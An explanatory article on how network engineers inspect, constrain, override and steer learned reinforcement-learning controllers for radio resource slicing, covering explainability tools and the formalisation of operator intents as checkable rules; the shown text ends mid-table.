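# Human override and intent-based steering of automated decisions

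## What it means to keep control of a learned controller

A learned controller is a program that repeatedly chooses actions for a running system, using a rule obtained through training. Such programs divide radio capacity in mobile networks, run cooling plants, move robots and operate software on people's behalf. Each has an operator, a domain expert who is responsible for the running system, such as a network engineer or a plant manager. Human override is any change to what the controller would have done, made by a person or by a rule that a person has set. In intent-based steering, the operator states an *intent*, which describes what the system should achieve or avoid without saying how, and a mechanism replaces some of the controller's choices with ones that serve the intent better.

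### Fifty blocks and three kinds of traffic

A base station assigns spectrum to phones and other devices in units called resource blocks, and a 10 MHz radio channel has 50 of them. Network slicing reserves some of those blocks for each class of traffic. In *EXPLORA*, Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues (2023) worked with a controller that serves three slices: one for video and bulk data, one for sensors and similar machines, and one for messages that must arrive with very little delay. For each slice, the controller sets the number of blocks and picks one of three scheduling methods for sharing them among the slice's users.

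Suppose the controller proposes 38 blocks for video, 4 for sensors and 8 for urgent messages. The engineer on duty thinks 8 is too few for urgent messages and would assign 15. Explaining the difference between these choices requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced the controller.

The *state* is the information the controller receives before it chooses. In this network it consists of ten successive measurements of three *performance indicators* for each slice, 90 numbers in all. The indicators are the transmission bitrate, the number of packets sent and the amount of data waiting in the buffer. A second neural network compresses the 90 numbers before the controller receives them, which makes the controller's choices harder to explain. The *action* is the combined choice of block counts and scheduling methods. If every block goes to some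 slice, there are in theory 1,326 ways to divide 50 blocks among the three slices and 27 combinations of schedulers, which gives 35,802 possible actions.

The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that leads from a state to an action, or more exactly to a probability for each action. After every action the training procedure computes a *reward* $r_t$, a number that stands in for what the designers want, and it adjusts the policy so as to make the expected value of

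$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

as large as possible. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and fixes how much the future counts. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away weighs about a third of an immediate one; at 0.99 it weighs about nine tenths.

In the controller that Fiandrino and colleagues studied, the reward is a weighted sum with one term per slice:

$$r_t = w_{\text{video}}\,\bar{b} + w_{\text{sensors}}\,\bar{p} + w_{\text{urgent}}\,\bar{q}$$

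Here $\bar{b}$ is the average bitrate of the video slice over the ten measurements, $\bar{p}$ the average number of packets sent in the sensor slice, and $\bar{q}$ the average amount of data queuing in the urgent slice. The first two weights are positive, and the third is negative because a long queue is bad. The researchers compared two versions of the controller, one with weights that favour video throughput and one with weights that favour the urgent slice. An example with invented figures shows how much this choice matters. The indicators are normalised to the range from −1 to 1, as in the study. The video-first weights are 0.8, 0.1 and −0.1, and the urgent-first weights are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.8.

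| Split (video / sensors / urgent) | Bitrate | Packets | Queue | Reward, video first | Reward, urgent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 / 4 / 8 (controller) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.67 | −0.45 |
| 30 / 5 / 15 (engineer) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

When a controller trained on the video-first weights proposes 38 blocks for video, it is working correctly according to those weights. The engineer ranks the outcomes differently, and she needs a way to put her ranking into effect.

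### Between the proposal and the network

That place exists because the controller's output is at first only a message. The network follows the Open RAN approach, which splits the radio part of a mobile network into software components with standard interfaces. Controllers run as applications on a shared platform whose control loops take between 10 milliseconds and one second, and a message router on that platform carries their commands towards the base station. Fiandrino and colleagues changed the routing so that the controller's message first goes to a second application, EXPLORA, which either forwards the action unchanged or replaces it. The router then passes the result on.

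They considered building the interceptor into the platform or into every controller, but preferred a separate application because it leaves both unchanged. The same application can also store each state, action and explanation for later debugging. Because the interceptor is separate, the engineer's control depends on the routing configuration and on whoever is allowed to edit it. Where nobody has deployed the interceptor, the router sends the controller's commands straight to the base station. The interceptor also has to finish within the control period, or the network has to wait.

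Interception can also happen earlier, while the controller is still comparing candidate actions. *SlicePlanner* (2026) describes a slicing controller that predicts a low, a middle and a high value of throughput and latency for each candidate. It ranks the candidates by the middle values but tests them against the service agreement using the pessimistic ones, low throughput and high latency. A language model then receives the ranked candidates and a set of control rules written in natural language, but it cannot issue an unchecked command.

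While the proposal of 38, 4 and 8 is held at the interception point, the engineer can respond in five ways. She can *inspect* it by looking up what happened to the urgent queue when the controller previously cut that slice to eight blocks, for instance in a graph that links past actions to their effects. She can *constrain* the controller with a standing limit, such as "the urgent slice never gets fewer than twelve blocks". Limits can also apply to decisions other than block counts. *SymbXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) lets an operator write logical rules, such as "schedule this user" and "schedule nobody in this group", for a different controller that picks which users to serve.

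She can *inhibit* the proposal, which means preventing its execution. The base station must still allocate something, so a default has to apply, and the natural one is to keep the previous split. A component that automatically lets permitted actions through and blocks or corrects the rest is called a *shield*. She can instead *replace* the proposal with 30, 5 and 15. When a mechanism makes such replacements to serve a stated intent, it is called *action steering*. In EXPLORA, the substitutes come from actions the controller has taken before, so their effects are on record.

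Finally, she can *take over* by stopping the controller and setting the blocks by hand for the evening, or by handing the job to a *backup controller*, a simpler program whose behaviour she understands better. Roboticists have the longest experience with takeovers, and they have found that the person and the program can end up repeatedly taking control from each other. Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, describe mobile robots in which both have equal authority to take control. A person switches to manual driving to explore a corner, the program registers the detour as poor performance and switches back, and the person switches again. They call this "conflict for control". In their simulated disaster site, 10 of 13 participants finished without a collision when the program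 took account of where the person was looking and heading, compared with 5 of 13 when it did not. An engineer who takes over the 50 blocks needs at least an assurance that the controller will not take them back.

Inspection alone changes nothing. The other four moves are overrides. The *override rate* is the share of the controller's decisions that they block, replace or reverse.

### What training leaves open

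When an engineer dislikes a learned controller's results, the right fix is often to correct the reward and retrain the controller. Override can seem to treat only a symptom, but retraining does not make it unnecessary.

One problem lies in the reward itself. The engineer cares whether an urgent message arrives in time, but the reward contains the average length of a queue, which Fiandrino and colleagues use as a proxy for delay. The average of ten measurements is the same whether the queue held 1,000 bytes throughout or stood empty nine times and then jumped to 10,000, and the second case may be the one in which an alarm comes late. Changing the weights does not remove the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned control in open radio networks, points out that shaping the reward does not guarantee that a controller meets its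 operational requirements. A large enough gain elsewhere in the sum can always outweigh a penalty. Some of the studies it reviews therefore remove the critical requirements from the reward and treat them as explicit limits during training. This is better, but a limit learned on training data still has to hold on traffic that the data did not contain.

Live traffic differs from the traffic used in training. Open RAN specifications require developers to train controllers offline before deployment. For the three-slice controller, data collection on a network emulator took two and a half months and training took 10 to 15 hours on one graphics processor, which is too long to repeat whenever conditions change. The training data came from a profile in which each video user received 4 Mbit/s, each sensor user 44.6 kbit/s on average and each urgent user 89.3 kbit/s. The researchers' second profile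 halves video demand, doubles urgent traffic and triples sensor traffic. A split between the slices that worked very well under the first profile may work poorly under the second. Further training on the live network can help a controller adapt, but the network has to carry traffic during that training.

The engineer may also have information that the controller lacks, such as that a hospital will test its alarm system at six o'clock or that a technician is about to switch off a neighbouring mast. The 90 numbers the controller receives don't reflect these events until the queue begins to grow. Open RAN has an interface for sending such "enrichment information" from slower planning software to the fast controllers, but a policy trained without that input cannot use it.

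The engineer has good reason to override the controller when she has information it lacks, or when her judgement of what matters differs from the weights in the reward. Override is not well founded when she has only looked at the same measurements and guessed differently, because the controller has handled far more of them and may well guess better.

### From undersea arms to radio networks

Engineers faced the underlying problem long before controllers could learn. In the 1970s, remotely operated vehicles began to do underwater work that was too deep or dangerous for divers, and small computers became cheap enough to run parts of the job. This led to *supervisory control*, in which a computer runs the machine by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person plans, monitors, and occasionally steps in to drive the machine directly or reprogram the computer. Sheridan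 and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced the field's best-known tool, a scale of ten levels of automation.

At level one, the person does the whole job up to execution. At level two the computer offers options, at level three it recommends one, and at level four it selects an action; the person can ignore the computer's input at all three levels. At level five, the computer carries out its choice if the person approves. At level six, it announces its choice early enough for the person to stop it. At level seven, it acts and then reports what it did, and at level eight, it reports only on request. At level nine, the computer determines whether to tell the person what it did, and at level ten, it also determines whether to do the job.

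The scale is useful, but a single number describes a whole system badly. A network might run at level eight for dividing blocks and at level five for switching off a mast. Later work therefore split the job into parts. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment in which 30 people ran a simulated control task, separated monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Automating the last part helped while everything worked, but it made people worse at recovering when the automation failed. The engineer's controller both selects and executes, so she will be out of practice when she has to take over. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described this kind of job, in which a person has very high responsibility and very little to do.

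Learned controllers add a difficulty that the undersea operators did not face. The operators' computers followed programs that somebody had written and could read, whereas the policy that divides the 50 blocks was learned and is stored in the weights of a neural network. Research on explainable controllers for open radio networks starts from this problem. Fiandrino and colleagues wrote for experts who want to keep full control of such a system and "consciously override or inhibit AI decisions" based on intents they have identified. Duttagupta and colleagues later expressed explanations and operators' rules in the same logical notation. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by converting the neural policy into a readable one built from concepts that operators define.

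In the EXPLORA experiments, "consciously" applies only to the choice of strategy. The researchers chose among three steering strategies, for example "improve the bitrate", and an algorithm made the replacements without any engineer looking at individual proposals.

### Approval, intervention and standing rules

Arrangements for human control differ in what happens when the person does nothing, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same. Under *approval before each action*, the proposal waits until someone approves it. This suits decisions that are rare or hard to undo. In a mobile network, it can work for changes to the slices themselves, which play out over minutes to hours, according to Lu and colleagues. It cannot work for the division of blocks, because a controller that decides twice a second produces 7,200 proposals an hour, too many for an engineer to read before approving.

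Under *supervision with power to intervene*, the action goes ahead unless the person stops it. The engineer no longer delays the network, but she has to notice that something is wrong, and the controller keeps acting while she decides what to do. If she needs one minute, a controller in the fast control loop carries out between 60 and 6,000 more decisions in that time. Her intervention therefore corrects the controller's ongoing behaviour but rarely prevents a particular action.

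*Rules set in advance* operate at the controller's pace. The minimum of twelve blocks for urgent messages applies to every proposal without anyone watching. Such a rule may be a *hard limit*, which nobody can set aside during operation, or a *soft limit*, which a person can dismiss. The engineer exercises her judgement when she writes the rule, so its weakness is that she has to foresee the cases. A minimum that protects the alarms on an ordinary evening will leave the sensors too few blocks on the night when a flood makes their readings the urgent ones.

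## Showing operators what the controller does and why

An engineer who sets a minimum of twelve blocks for urgent messages, or stops a proposal of 38, 4 and 8, is judging that her choice is better than the controller's. To judge well, she needs to know what the controller is about to do, what has usually followed when it did the same thing before, and what it could do instead. The first is easy to show her once an interceptor holds the proposal, but the other two require records and a way to read them. She will probably also ask why the controller proposed only eight blocks for urgent messages, which is the hardest question to answer.

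*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. An engineer reviewing one proposed action needs an explanation of that action, but to write a standing rule she needs to understand the policy. She may also want a *counterfactual* explanation, which shows how the measurements would have to differ for the controller to choose another action. Saulières notes that research on reinforcement learning has produced few of these.

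### Why the usual tools failed

A common way to explain a single decision is to score each input's influence on it. The SHAP method compares the controller's output with and without each input, over many combinations of the other inputs, and averages the differences. Another approach is to fit a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to a record of the controller's inputs and choices, and then read the tree. Fiandrino and colleagues tried both methods on the three-slice controller, and neither produced anything an engineer could use.

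The main obstacle was the *autoencoder*, the neural network that compresses the 90 measurements into nine numbers with no units or names. SHAP scored these numbers precisely, but an engineer who learns which one mattered most for a change of scheduler still doesn't know whether the urgent queue had grown.

SHAP was also slow, taking about 26 hours in experiments with four or more users, although each experiment covered only 30 minutes of network operation. EXPLORA, the researchers' own tool, took 2.3 seconds on average. The two times are for different jobs, since SHAP repeatedly queries the controller and EXPLORA summarises a log of what happened. In *SIA*, however, Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) measured only 141 milliseconds for one SHAP explanation of a different network controller, which is still too long for the fastest control loops.

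Fiandrino and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict the controller's complete action from the nine compressed numbers. The trees were fast but often wrong. Across six configurations, they predicted between 18.74% and 58.52% of the actions correctly. This is far better than random guessing among thousands of possible actions, so the trees had learned something about the controller's behavior. But even the best missed about four in ten actions, so an engineer who studied it would often learn how the tree decides rather than how the controller does. The test doesn't show how well trees would predict actions from the original 90 measurements.

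### A graph of past actions

Fiandrino and colleagues stopped trying to trace each action back to its inputs. They recorded what happened after each action instead, which anyone can observe whether or not an autoencoder stands in between. EXPLORA stores this record as an *attributed graph*

$$G = (N, E, B)$$

where $N$ is the set of nodes, $E$ the set of arrows between them and $B$ the set of attributes attached to the nodes. Each node is one complete action. Its attributes are the measurements that followed, with one distribution for each of the three performance indicators in each of the three slices. An arrow from one node to another means that the controller took the second action directly after the first.

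In one example of how the graph grows, the controller gives 36 blocks to video, 3 to sensors and 11 to urgent messages, and picks a scheduling method for each slice. EXPLORA creates a node for this combination, waits 250 milliseconds, and attaches the resulting bitrates, packet counts and queue sizes. In the next step the controller keeps the same block allocation but changes all three schedulers. Because this is a different action, EXPLORA adds a second node with its own measurements and draws an arrow to it. When the controller then returns to the first action, EXPLORA draws an arrow back and adds the new measurements to the first node, which now holds two samples. After half an hour, a frequently used node holds a distribution, and the engineer can look up how long the urgent queue usually was after that action.

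The same graph gives her a list of alternatives, since every other node is an action with a recorded outcome. It omits actions the controller never took, so if 30, 5 and 15 is not in the record, she has to estimate its effect herself. A node the controller visited only once has a single sample, which may reflect a brief burst of traffic.

A graph with many nodes is hard to read, so EXPLORA adds a summary. It sorts the transitions between steps into four classes, according to whether the block counts change and whether the schedulers change. For every arrow in the graph, EXPLORA calculates how much each indicator changed. It then fits a decision tree that predicts the class from those changes. Trees are useful here because their inputs are now bitrates, packets and queues.

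For the version of the controller that favours video, the tree showed that changing only the schedulers was associated with stable throughput and small changes in the other indicators. Changing only the block counts was associated with lower throughput or fewer packets. The controller changed both the schedulers and the block counts in about half of the steps. It repeated an action exactly in about 5%, mostly when the indicators were steady. An engineer can learn from this that changing only the schedulers is usually harmless and that changes to the block counts deserve a closer look.

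Fiandrino and colleagues describe these results in terms of purpose, saying that the controller uses a certain kind of transition to reduce throughput or to sustain it. The data support only the weaker claim that the transition and the change in throughput tended to occur together. Traffic also affects the indicators. In the version that favours urgent messages, one transition had the opposite effect on packet counts from the others in its class, which they attributed to a momentary deviation in traffic. Smaller deviations of the same kind affect every measurement in the graph.

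This can mislead an engineer badly when the controller picks different actions for different conditions. In the invented record below, the numbers are average lengths of the urgent queue.

| Blocks for urgent messages | Quiet traffic | Heavy traffic | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 kB (90 decisions) | 90 kB (10 decisions) | 18 kB |
| 15 | 5 kB (10 decisions) | 50 kB (90 decisions) | 45.5 kB |

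Fifteen blocks give the shorter queue in both quiet and heavy traffic. The overall average queue is longer with fifteen blocks, however, because the controller mostly chose that setting when traffic was heavy. An engineer who compared only the two nodes would conclude that more blocks make the queue longer. She needs to see the record split by situation, which requires a compact way of describing situations because exact measurements almost never repeat.

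### From numbers to logical terms

Duttagupta and colleagues' SymbXRL supplies such a description by translating each measurement into a term of first-order logic, a formal language for stating properties of things and relations between them. The term `inc(users, Q4)` means that the number of connected users has increased and is now in the highest quarter of values seen so far.

Suppose the boundaries between the quarters are 20, 35 and 50 users, and the count rises from 41 to 58. The first part of the term is `inc` because the count rose; a fall would give `dec`, and no change would give `const`. The last part is `Q4` because the new value is above 50. An algorithm updates the boundaries as measurements arrive. For the three-slice controller, SymbXRL averages the ten measurements of each indicator, then translates the average.

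Actions are treated similarly, except that block counts go into fixed bands whose width the operator can choose. With five bands of ten physical resource blocks (PRBs) each, cutting the urgent slice from 14 blocks to 8 is written as `dec(PRB, C2, C1)`, a decrease from the second band to the first.

The translation discards a lot of detail. A jump from 20 users to 90 and a rise from 51 to 60 both become `inc(users, Q4)`. Eleven blocks and fourteen blocks fall into the same band, so an engineer who has set a minimum of twelve can't tell from the term whether the controller respected it. Averaging the ten measurements hides short bursts, as it does in the reward. The quarters are also relative to what the network has recently experienced, so the same term can describe 58 users in one week and 300 in another. Duttagupta and colleagues accept some loss of detail and argue that it stays tolerable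 if one has a clear idea of what to explain, but an engineer still needs the original numbers to check a limit written in absolute terms.

In return she gets a much smaller vocabulary. Duttagupta and colleagues count 180 nodes for the three-slice controller under their scheme and 31,752 under EXPLORA's. For a controller that chooses which of seven users to serve, the counts are 75 and 128. The three-slice counts measure different things. The 31,752 is the number of possible actions if every slice gets at least one block, whereas a real EXPLORA graph contains only the actions the controller has taken. The 180 terms describe one slice at a time. That leaves 60 terms per slice, which combine into up to $60^3 = 216{,}000$ joint descriptions for three slices, although many of those could never occur. The factors that Duttagupta and colleagues list also don't multiply to 180. Three slices, three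 directions of change and three schedulers give 135 terms with the five bands in their table and 270 with the ten in their text. The vocabulary is small on any of these counts because it describes the slices separately, but the engineer and the controller disagree about a trade-off between slices.

The terms make it easy to count how often the controller repeats a behaviour. The version that favours video kept a constant, high number of blocks for the video slice in 93% of the recorded cases and reacted to traffic mainly by changing schedulers. The version that favours urgent messages varied its choices more, but its urgent queue was only slightly shorter. Duttagupta and colleagues conclude that changing the weights in the reward was not enough to get the behaviour they wanted. This is useful to an engineer deciding whether to retrain a controller or constrain it.

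### Influence scores and what they measure

Some controllers also receive forecasts, so the engineer may want to know whether the controller is reacting to the present or to the prediction. The SIA system, from the same research groups, adds the forecast to the logical term. In one example, throughput rises 27.6%, from 12.3 to 15.7 Mbit/s. This is well above the 5% that SIA treats as noise, so the term begins with `inc`. The new value falls into the fourth of five equal bands of past values, which is labeled `High`. The forecast for the next four steps runs from 14.9 down to 9.7, a loss of about 1.7 Mbit/s per step, which counts as `Dropping` compared with earlier forecasts. The full term is `inc(tput, High, Dropping)`.

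SIA keeps one graph for each indicator, with at most 45 nodes, one for each combination of three directions, five bands and three trends. Jabbari and colleagues found that fewer than three bands made the explanations too general, and more than seven made the system slow to collect enough cases.

From these graphs SIA calculates an *influence score* for each indicator at each decision. It first looks up how often the controller took each action when indicator $k$ was in its present state, which gives a distribution $P_k$. It averages these distributions over all indicators to get a baseline $P_\emptyset$. The score is

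$$IS_k = D_{KL}(P_k \,\|\, P_\emptyset) \times \delta(a_t, a_k^*)$$

The first factor, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the indicator's distribution differs from the baseline. The second reduces the score when the controller's latest action $a_t$ is far from $a_k^*$, its most frequent action in that state.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the controller has given urgent messages more blocks in 90% of cases when the queue was very long. It did so in 50% of cases with the present bitrate, and in 50% with the present packet count. The baseline is then 63%, and the divergence is 0.19 for the queue and 0.04 for each of the other two. If the controller now adds blocks, SIA reports the queue as the main influence. The calculation takes about 0.65 milliseconds, so an engineer could see the result beside every proposal.

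However, the score uses counts of past states and actions and nothing from the controller's neural network, so it would be the same for any controller with the same history. If bitrate and packet count always rise together, both get the same score, even if the network ignores one of them. SHAP has faults, but it does test the network's computation from outside, by changing the inputs and checking whether the output changes.

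The history is enough for many purposes. If a cut to eight blocks has nearly always preceded a long queue, the engineer can act on that without knowing what happened inside the network. When conditions are new, the correlations in the record may not hold, so she needs an account of the computation. The controller will probably respond when a hospital tests its alarms if it responds to the queue itself, but it may not if it responds to something that only rose and fell with the queue in the training data.

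### Replacing the network with formulas and rules

An explanation matches the controller's computation if the controller runs the readable description itself. Saulières's survey distinguishes policies in a readable form, such as rules or equations, from *surrogates*, which are readable models trained to imitate an opaque policy. It lists 54 works of the first kind and 34 of the second.

DeRAN, the system described in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, starts as a surrogate for a neural controller and then replaces it. DeRAN's developers first train the neural controller, called the teacher, and record its decisions. Experts name a few *concepts* that operators already use and list the measurements that belong to each. The task of dividing blocks uses four concepts: demand for video and bulk data, stress in the urgent slice, load on the slices, and channel quality. Small neural networks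 learn to compute a value between 0 and 1 for each concept, using only that concept's measurements. A search procedure then looks for short formulas that reproduce the teacher's outputs from these values.

For the urgent slice, one run produced

$$z_{\text{urgent}} = 1.74\,c_1 + 1.26\,c_1^2 + 0.62\,c_1 c_2 - 0.74\,c_3$$

where $c_1$ is stress in the urgent slice, $c_2$ the load and $c_3$ the channel quality. With load and channel quality both at 0.5, raising the stress from 0.2 to 0.8 lifts the score from 0.09 to 2.08. An engineer can check that the slice's claim on blocks grows with stress, that it grows faster as stress gets higher, and that a good channel reduces it. She could do the same for any situation she is worried about, including ones that have never occurred.

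DeRAN produces rules for deciding whether to move a phone to a neighbouring cell. One rule moves the phone if the neighbour's signal exceeds the current cell's by more than 0.12 and the neighbour's load is below 0.47, both on the concepts' scale.

The developers tested both policies on an indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones, in five runs of 10,000 decisions each.

| | Dividing blocks | Moving phones between cells |
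|---|---|---|
| Share of the teacher's cumulative reward | 78% | 87% |
| Median reward as a share of the teacher's median | 87% | 92% |
| Symbols in the readable policy | 56 | 26 |
| Share of cumulative reward with a neural network in place of the formulas or rules | 87% | 87% |

The last row shows how much readability reduces performance, because that variant uses the same concepts. For moving phones, there is no measurable loss. For dividing blocks, short formulas perform about nine percentage points worse than a network that would take 3,217 symbols to write down.

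These figures measure how much reward the readable policy keeps, not how often it makes the same choice as the teacher. Two policies can earn similar rewards through different decisions, and these two evidently did to some extent, since users missed their throughput targets in 3.6% of cases under DeRAN and 7.4% under the teacher. The difference hardly matters if DeRAN runs the network, but if the teacher still runs it and an engineer reads the formulas to understand the teacher, the two need to agree on individual decisions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this agreement, the *activation rate*, which records how well extracted rules match an agent's behaviour, separately for each action. A policy might match the teacher well on routine splits and badly on rare emergency ones, which total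 reward would not show.

Even when DeRAN is in control, its formulas explain only part of each decision. The concept values still come from neural networks, though the engineer can check which measurements drive them. A shield also corrects the formulas' output and sometimes replaces it with an earlier decision that turned out well, so an engineer who reads the formula also needs to know whether the shield changed the result. Without the shield, DeRAN achieves 62% of the teacher's reward instead of 78%.

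### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The best evidence that explanations expose faults comes from researchers who used them for debugging. Jabbari and colleagues examined a controller that schedules users in groups and found that its most common action, giving everything to the group with the best channel, earned a reward of 0.73, while giving that group 85% earned 0.80. They traced this to the fairness term in the reward, which approaches its maximum as data accumulates and then barely changes with the controller's actions.

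In another case, they studied a video-streaming controller that received a bandwidth forecast. Its record of past throughput had no matching forecast, and the controller gave the most weight to the wrong moments in that record. Its average bitrate was 1.8% higher than that of a controller without forecasts. After the researchers gave both inputs the same time structure, the difference rose to 9%. In the same step, they also added forecasts of two more indicators and changed the forecasting model, so the alignment may not account for all of the improvement.

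In both cases experts had plenty of time to look for design faults, but the engineer has to judge a single proposal while the network is running. None of the papers on EXPLORA, SymbXRL, SIA and DeRAN reports a test with operators. Duttagupta and colleagues claim that SymbXRL's explanations are easier for people to understand. This is plausible, since `inc(users, Q4)` is easier to read than a table of measurements, but they assessed the explanations' compactness and clarity themselves.

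According to Veronese and colleagues, research on explainable reinforcement learning relies on user studies for most of its evaluation. These studies use criteria such as whether people understand an explanation and whether they prefer it. Neither criterion measures whether people catch mistakes, and someone who understands and likes an explanation can still approve a bad decision because of it.

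A suitable test would give engineers a mixture of good and bad proposals, some with explanations and some without, and count separately the good proposals they block and the bad ones they allow. A single accuracy score is not enough. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are bad. Without explanations, an engineer blocks 12 bad proposals and 16 good ones, so she is right 76 times. With explanations, she blocks 6 bad proposals and 4 good ones, so she is right 82 times. Her accuracy has improved, but she now allows 14 bad proposals instead of 8, which is a worse result if a bad proposal can delay an alarm.

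We have reason to expect this pattern from explanations built on past records, because EXPLORA and SIA produce their output the same way for good and bad decisions, and it looks equally orderly for both. When the hospital is about to test its alarms, the record for eight urgent blocks may show a short queue on hundreds of ordinary evenings. That record would be accurate, but it would reassure an engineer who ought to intervene. She would not see the problem from the number of past cases, since there are plenty. She would have to notice that none of them included an alarm test.

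## Turning an operator's intent into a rule the machine can check

On the evening of a football match, the engineer's intent for the network is "keep urgent traffic fast during the match, but do not starve the sensors". A colleague would understand this, but a program can check each proposal for the 50 blocks against it only if someone specifies how much delay still counts as fast, when the match ends and how long the sensors can wait. Each of these details can differ from what she meant.

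### What counts as an intent

*Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) defines intent as a set of goals a network should meet and outcomes it should deliver, stated without specifying how to achieve them. The document, also known as RFC 9315, comes from an internet research group and is not a formal standard. It distinguishes intent from rules that prescribe an action for a given condition. (Network engineers call such rules policies, a different sense of the word from a controller's learned policy.) For example, an instruction to maximise the use of the network unless service levels fall 20% below their historical average is an intent, while one to send an alert when a link's load passes a threshold is a rule.

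By this definition, the engineer's sentence is an intent, but her standing minimum of twelve blocks for urgent messages is a rule. The minimum stays at twelve even on an evening when that is too few. An intent would still apply that evening, but a program has to work out how many blocks it requires.

3GPP, the consortium that writes the standards for mobile networks, has given intents a fixed structure. The current version is ETSI's *LTE; 5G; Management and orchestration; Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2026). An intent consists of one or more *expectations*. Each expectation names an object, such as a slice or a geographical area, and sets targets for it. A target has three parts:

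$$\text{target} = [\text{name},\ \text{condition},\ \text{value range}]$$

The engineer's wish for fast urgent traffic could become the target [queue, is less than, 20 kB] for the urgent slice. The match becomes a *context*, a condition under which the target applies, such as [time, is within, 18:00–20:00]. Contexts have the same three parts as targets, but the standard keeps them separate so that the management system doesn't treat a condition as a target. For example, an operator might want fewer than 2% of radio links to fail when the load is above 50%. If the load is not marked as a context, the system could try to keep it above 50%.

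Once an intent is active, the management system reports at the end of each observation period whether it is fulfilled. The report can include the value achieved for each target. If the network stops meeting an intent it met earlier, the intent's status changes to "degraded". If the system can do nothing more, the status becomes "fulfilment failed" until somebody modifies or deletes the intent. These reports matter because a network can meet an intent at first and then gradually stop meeting it, which Clemm and colleagues call *intent drift*.

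### One sentence in four forms

The table shows four ways to write the engineer's sentence, with invented numbers. She estimates that in match traffic the urgent slice needs 22 blocks and the sensors need 8.

| Form | The sentence in this form |
|---|---|
| Numerical limit | From 18:00 to 20:00, the average urgent queue is below 20 kB and the average sensor queue is below 5 kB |
| Logical rule over actions | During the match, every action gives urgent messages at least 22 blocks and sensors at least 8 |
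| Temporal-logic formula | During the match, the urgent queue is always below 20 kB, and the sensor queue falls below 1 kB at least once in every ten seconds |
| Weights in a reward | 0.5 × share of urgent need met + 0.1 × share of sensor need met + 0.4 × share of video need met |

The numerical limit is closest to the 3GPP structure. It describes outcomes and lets the controller choose how to reach them. But an average can hide starvation, just as it hides bursts in the reward. If 50 kB of sensor data waited for ten minutes and the queue was otherwise empty, the average would be 4.2 kB, which is within the limit. A limit on every measurement would be too strict, since sensor data can easily wait a few seconds.

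A logical rule over actions has the advantage that a program can check it before anything happens, because it needs only the proposal and the time. Duttagupta and colleagues write such rules in first-order logic. One of their examples throttles every user $u$ whose data use exceeds the limit $L$ of the user's plan:

$$\forall u\,\bigl(\text{Exceeds}(u, L) \Rightarrow \text{Throttle}(u)\bigr)$$

The engineer's rule has a similar form:

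$$\forall a\,\bigl(\text{Match} \Rightarrow \text{urgent}(a) \ge 22 \,\wedge\, \text{sensors}(a) \ge 8\bigr)$$

where $a$ is any action the controller proposes. The weakness lies in the numbers 22 and 8, which are her estimates. If reception is poor, each block carries less data, and the urgent queue can grow even though every action obeys the rule.

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}$ means "at every moment from now until $T$" and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}$ means "at some moment from now until $T$". With time in seconds, the urgent queue $q_u$ and the sensor queue $q_s$ in kilobytes, and a match window of two hours, the sentence becomes

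$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,7200]}\,(q_u < 20)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}_{[0,7200]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,(q_s < 1)$$

The second half captures the meaning of "starve" better than an average does, because it allows short waits and forbids long ones. We can also calculate by how much the formula holds or fails. If the urgent queue peaks at 17 kB, the first half holds with 3 kB to spare. If the sensor queue never falls below 4 kB during some ten-second stretch, the second half fails by 3 kB, and so does the whole formula.

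The drawback is that nobody can tell the sensors have waited too long until the ten seconds are over, and by then a controller that decides twice a second has made 20 decisions. To block a bad proposal in time, a component has to predict what the proposal will do to the queues.

Unlike limits and logical rules, weights in a reward set how much of one thing is worth giving up for another. The engineer must also decide how much video matters, which she didn't mention in her sentence. But no single action can violate a set of weights, so a program can't check an action against them. Weights also take effect only through training, unless the developers built the controller to accept new ones as an input. Either way the result is uncertain, as the urgent-first version of the three-slice controller showed.

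For control during operation, the engineer would do best to combine these forms. The temporal formula is closest to what she means, so she can use it to judge how the evening went. The machine can enforce the rule over actions on each proposal, and she can revise the rule's numbers when the evening doesn't satisfy the formula.

### When the intents do not fit together

The engineer's two requirements take 30 blocks and leave 20 for video. A broadcaster streaming the match over the same network then submits an intent that needs 28 blocks, bringing the total required to 58.

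A program that compares intents two at a time would miss this conflict. Urgent messages and sensors together need 30 blocks, sensors and video need 36, and urgent messages and video need exactly 50, so each pair fits but all three together do not. ETSI's definition covers this case because it describes a conflict as one between two or more targets, expectations or intents. The program also has to repeat the check as conditions change, because a slice with poor reception needs more blocks to carry the same data.

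Conflicts can also come from outside the set of intents. Lu and colleagues point out that separately developed applications may act on the same network resources. An application that switches off part of the channel to save energy could leave fewer than 50 blocks, too few for intents that previously fitted.

When the management system finds a conflict, it can suspend an intent, propose a changed one or suggest another time. The people who state the intents can guide the system by ranking the intents by importance, giving them explicit priorities, or supplying a *utility function*, a formula that gives each possible outcome a value. These methods divide the 50 blocks very differently.

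| Method | Video | Sensors | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks needed | 28 | 8 | 22 |
| Weighted sum with the weights above | 28 | 0 | 22 |
| Same weights on logarithms | 22 | 6 | 22 |
| Strict order: urgent, sensors, video | 20 | 8 | 22 |
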